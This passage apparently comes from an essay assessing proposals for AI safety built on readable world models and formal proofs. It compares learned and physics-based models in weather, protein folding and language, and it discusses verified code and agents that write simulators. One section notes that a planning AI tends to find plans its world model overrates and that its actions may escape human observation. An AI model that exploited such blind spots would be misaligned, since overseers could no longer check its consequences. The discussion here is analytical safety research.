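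Some of the accuracy gap in the two fields therefore probably came from how the models were fitted and what information they used, rather than from readability. But I doubt this explains most of the gap for proteins, because Baker's group also used networks and alignments to predict constraints for Rosetta and still finished far behind AlphaFold 2.

### Where theory-derived code still leads

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are also a biased sample, because they are well known partly as fields in which learned models overtook physics-based codes. No learned model has replaced the codes that astronomers use to predict the motion of planets. These codes step the equations of gravity forward and can predict eclipses to within a minute decades in advance.

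A computer can apply the theory of planetary motion directly at the scale that matters. The laws of the atmosphere are just as well established, but thunderclouds are too small for a weather model's grid. Proteins also have a good underlying theory, but the quantum calculations are too slow. Simulation codes in both fields therefore use approximations and fitted constants where they can't apply the theory directly.

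Many systems that people build are more like planetary motion in this respect. Engineers design them to follow written rules, so a readable model of them may lose little or no accuracy. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with targets of this kind, such as computers that nobody can log into without valid credentials.

### Fields with little theory

We have worse theories for most of human life than for the weather, but readable models don't always lose more accuracy in those areas. The loss is the gap between the readable model and the best available one, which is small when no model predicts well. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a challenge in which 160 teams used thousands of variables to predict six outcomes for families, such as a child's school grades at age 15. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables.

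In language, by contrast, linguists never wrote readable rules that could translate nearly as well as today's networks. The loss from requiring a readable model therefore seems largest where data contain many regularities that nobody has managed to write down. An advanced AI system would need to predict some things of this kind, including what people will say and how they will respond to it. For such areas the conclusion is plausible, but language supports it better than weather or proteins do.

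### How accurate a safety model has to be

A world model used for safety doesn't have to be the most accurate one available. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it need not be complete or make precise predictions, as long as it covers the effects that matter to the specification. Suppose a household robot must never hit anyone and needs half a second to stop. If people in the house move at no more than two metres per second, the robot can allow for a person coming up to one metre closer while it stops, without predicting where the person will go.

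The system must then give up some actions, and it must give up more as the plan gets longer. In ten seconds the same person could be anywhere within 20 metres, so requiring a plan to be safe wherever the person goes would rule out almost any movement in the house. A model that lists every possible response is even less useful for judging a new medicine or an economic policy over several years. Those judgments require estimates of which outcomes are likely, so accuracy matters again.

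Ruling out disasters can also be harder than predicting ordinary days. About four in ten heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected physics ensemble. A safety model could compensate with wider margins, but it would then raise more false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world can't be too complex to model accurately, because a dangerous AI system would itself need an accurate model to carry out complicated plans reliably. This is a reasonable argument that accurate models could exist, but it doesn't show that people could read them.

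### Predictors that pursue no goals

GraphCast and AlphaFold 2 predict fixed quantities and don't choose actions. Forecasters can check GraphCast's forecasts against the next day's weather without knowing how it works, so they lose little by using a network they can't read. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge arises when a system picks actions whose consequences people can't fully observe. The two cases therefore help measure how much requiring readable models would reduce accuracy, but they provide little evidence about the benefits of readability.

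Planning also changes which errors matter. A system that searches many plans for the best predicted result tends to find plans that its world model overrates, just as a search through a million protein shapes tends to find those whose energies the code miscalculates. Average accuracy on past data, which is what most of the weather and protein scores measure, is a poor measure of these errors. Readable models have them too, but a person may be able to spot the faulty assumption behind a plan that looks too good.

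### What a proof about code leaves open

Verified code now takes much less work to produce because of AI, which weakens one practical objection to these proposals. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found long-unnoticed bugs. Verification like this had usually taken experts years. Tegmark reports that when people supplied only the specification, AI wrote both working code and a proof in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language.

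The proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a proof applies only to its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is increasingly choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

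Proofs about a world model's code cannot show that the model is accurate, which is a serious limitation. Someone could prove that ECMWF's convection scheme conserves water, or that the code correctly applies its formula for how much air a rising plume draws in, but not that the formula's constant, 0.00175, is right for real clouds. Only observations can show that, and they can never cover every situation. If AI instead translated a network into code and proved that the two always gave the same answers, the code would reproduce all the network's mistakes.

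### Simulators that AI agents write

AI agents might still produce readable code that is more accurate than anything people have written. Lamb also tested this by asking ten language models to invent formulas for rain formation. Each model produced ten candidates and revised them over four rounds, using its errors in training simulations as feedback. Of the 100 final candidates, 19 had a lower error in the amount of rain than the best published formula, Seifert and Beheng's. Only two beat the refitted version of that formula, both by a small margin, and they came from Claude Opus 5.5.

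The comparison with the refitted formula is more informative, because the published constants came from different reference data. The best candidate kept part of Seifert and Beheng's formula and changed its correction terms, so it improved on existing theory rather than proposing a new one. Feedback lowered the median error for eight of the ten language models, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one. Longer searches of 12 rounds helped both models Lamb tried them on. Lamb cautions that a formula that works well in isolation may do worse inside a full climate model.

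Agents still need substantial support in other fields. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) surveys agents for fluid flow, molecular dynamics and other simulations, and concludes that general-purpose language models need specialist knowledge, feedback from runs and repeated correction. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent built physical models for three earlier quantum experiments and rejected some that looked promising but made no physical sense, though experts still had to check its work. The agents that wrote their own protein prediction programs did far worse than AlphaFold 3 when they had no template.

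These results are early, and the agents are improving quickly. Researchers have already used them to build an entire Earth system model, LegoESM. But making code easier to produce doesn't necessarily make it readable. Lamb warns that agents can produce ever larger and more complex programs with subtle errors, and ECMWF's staff already struggle to understand the two million lines of code that people wrote.
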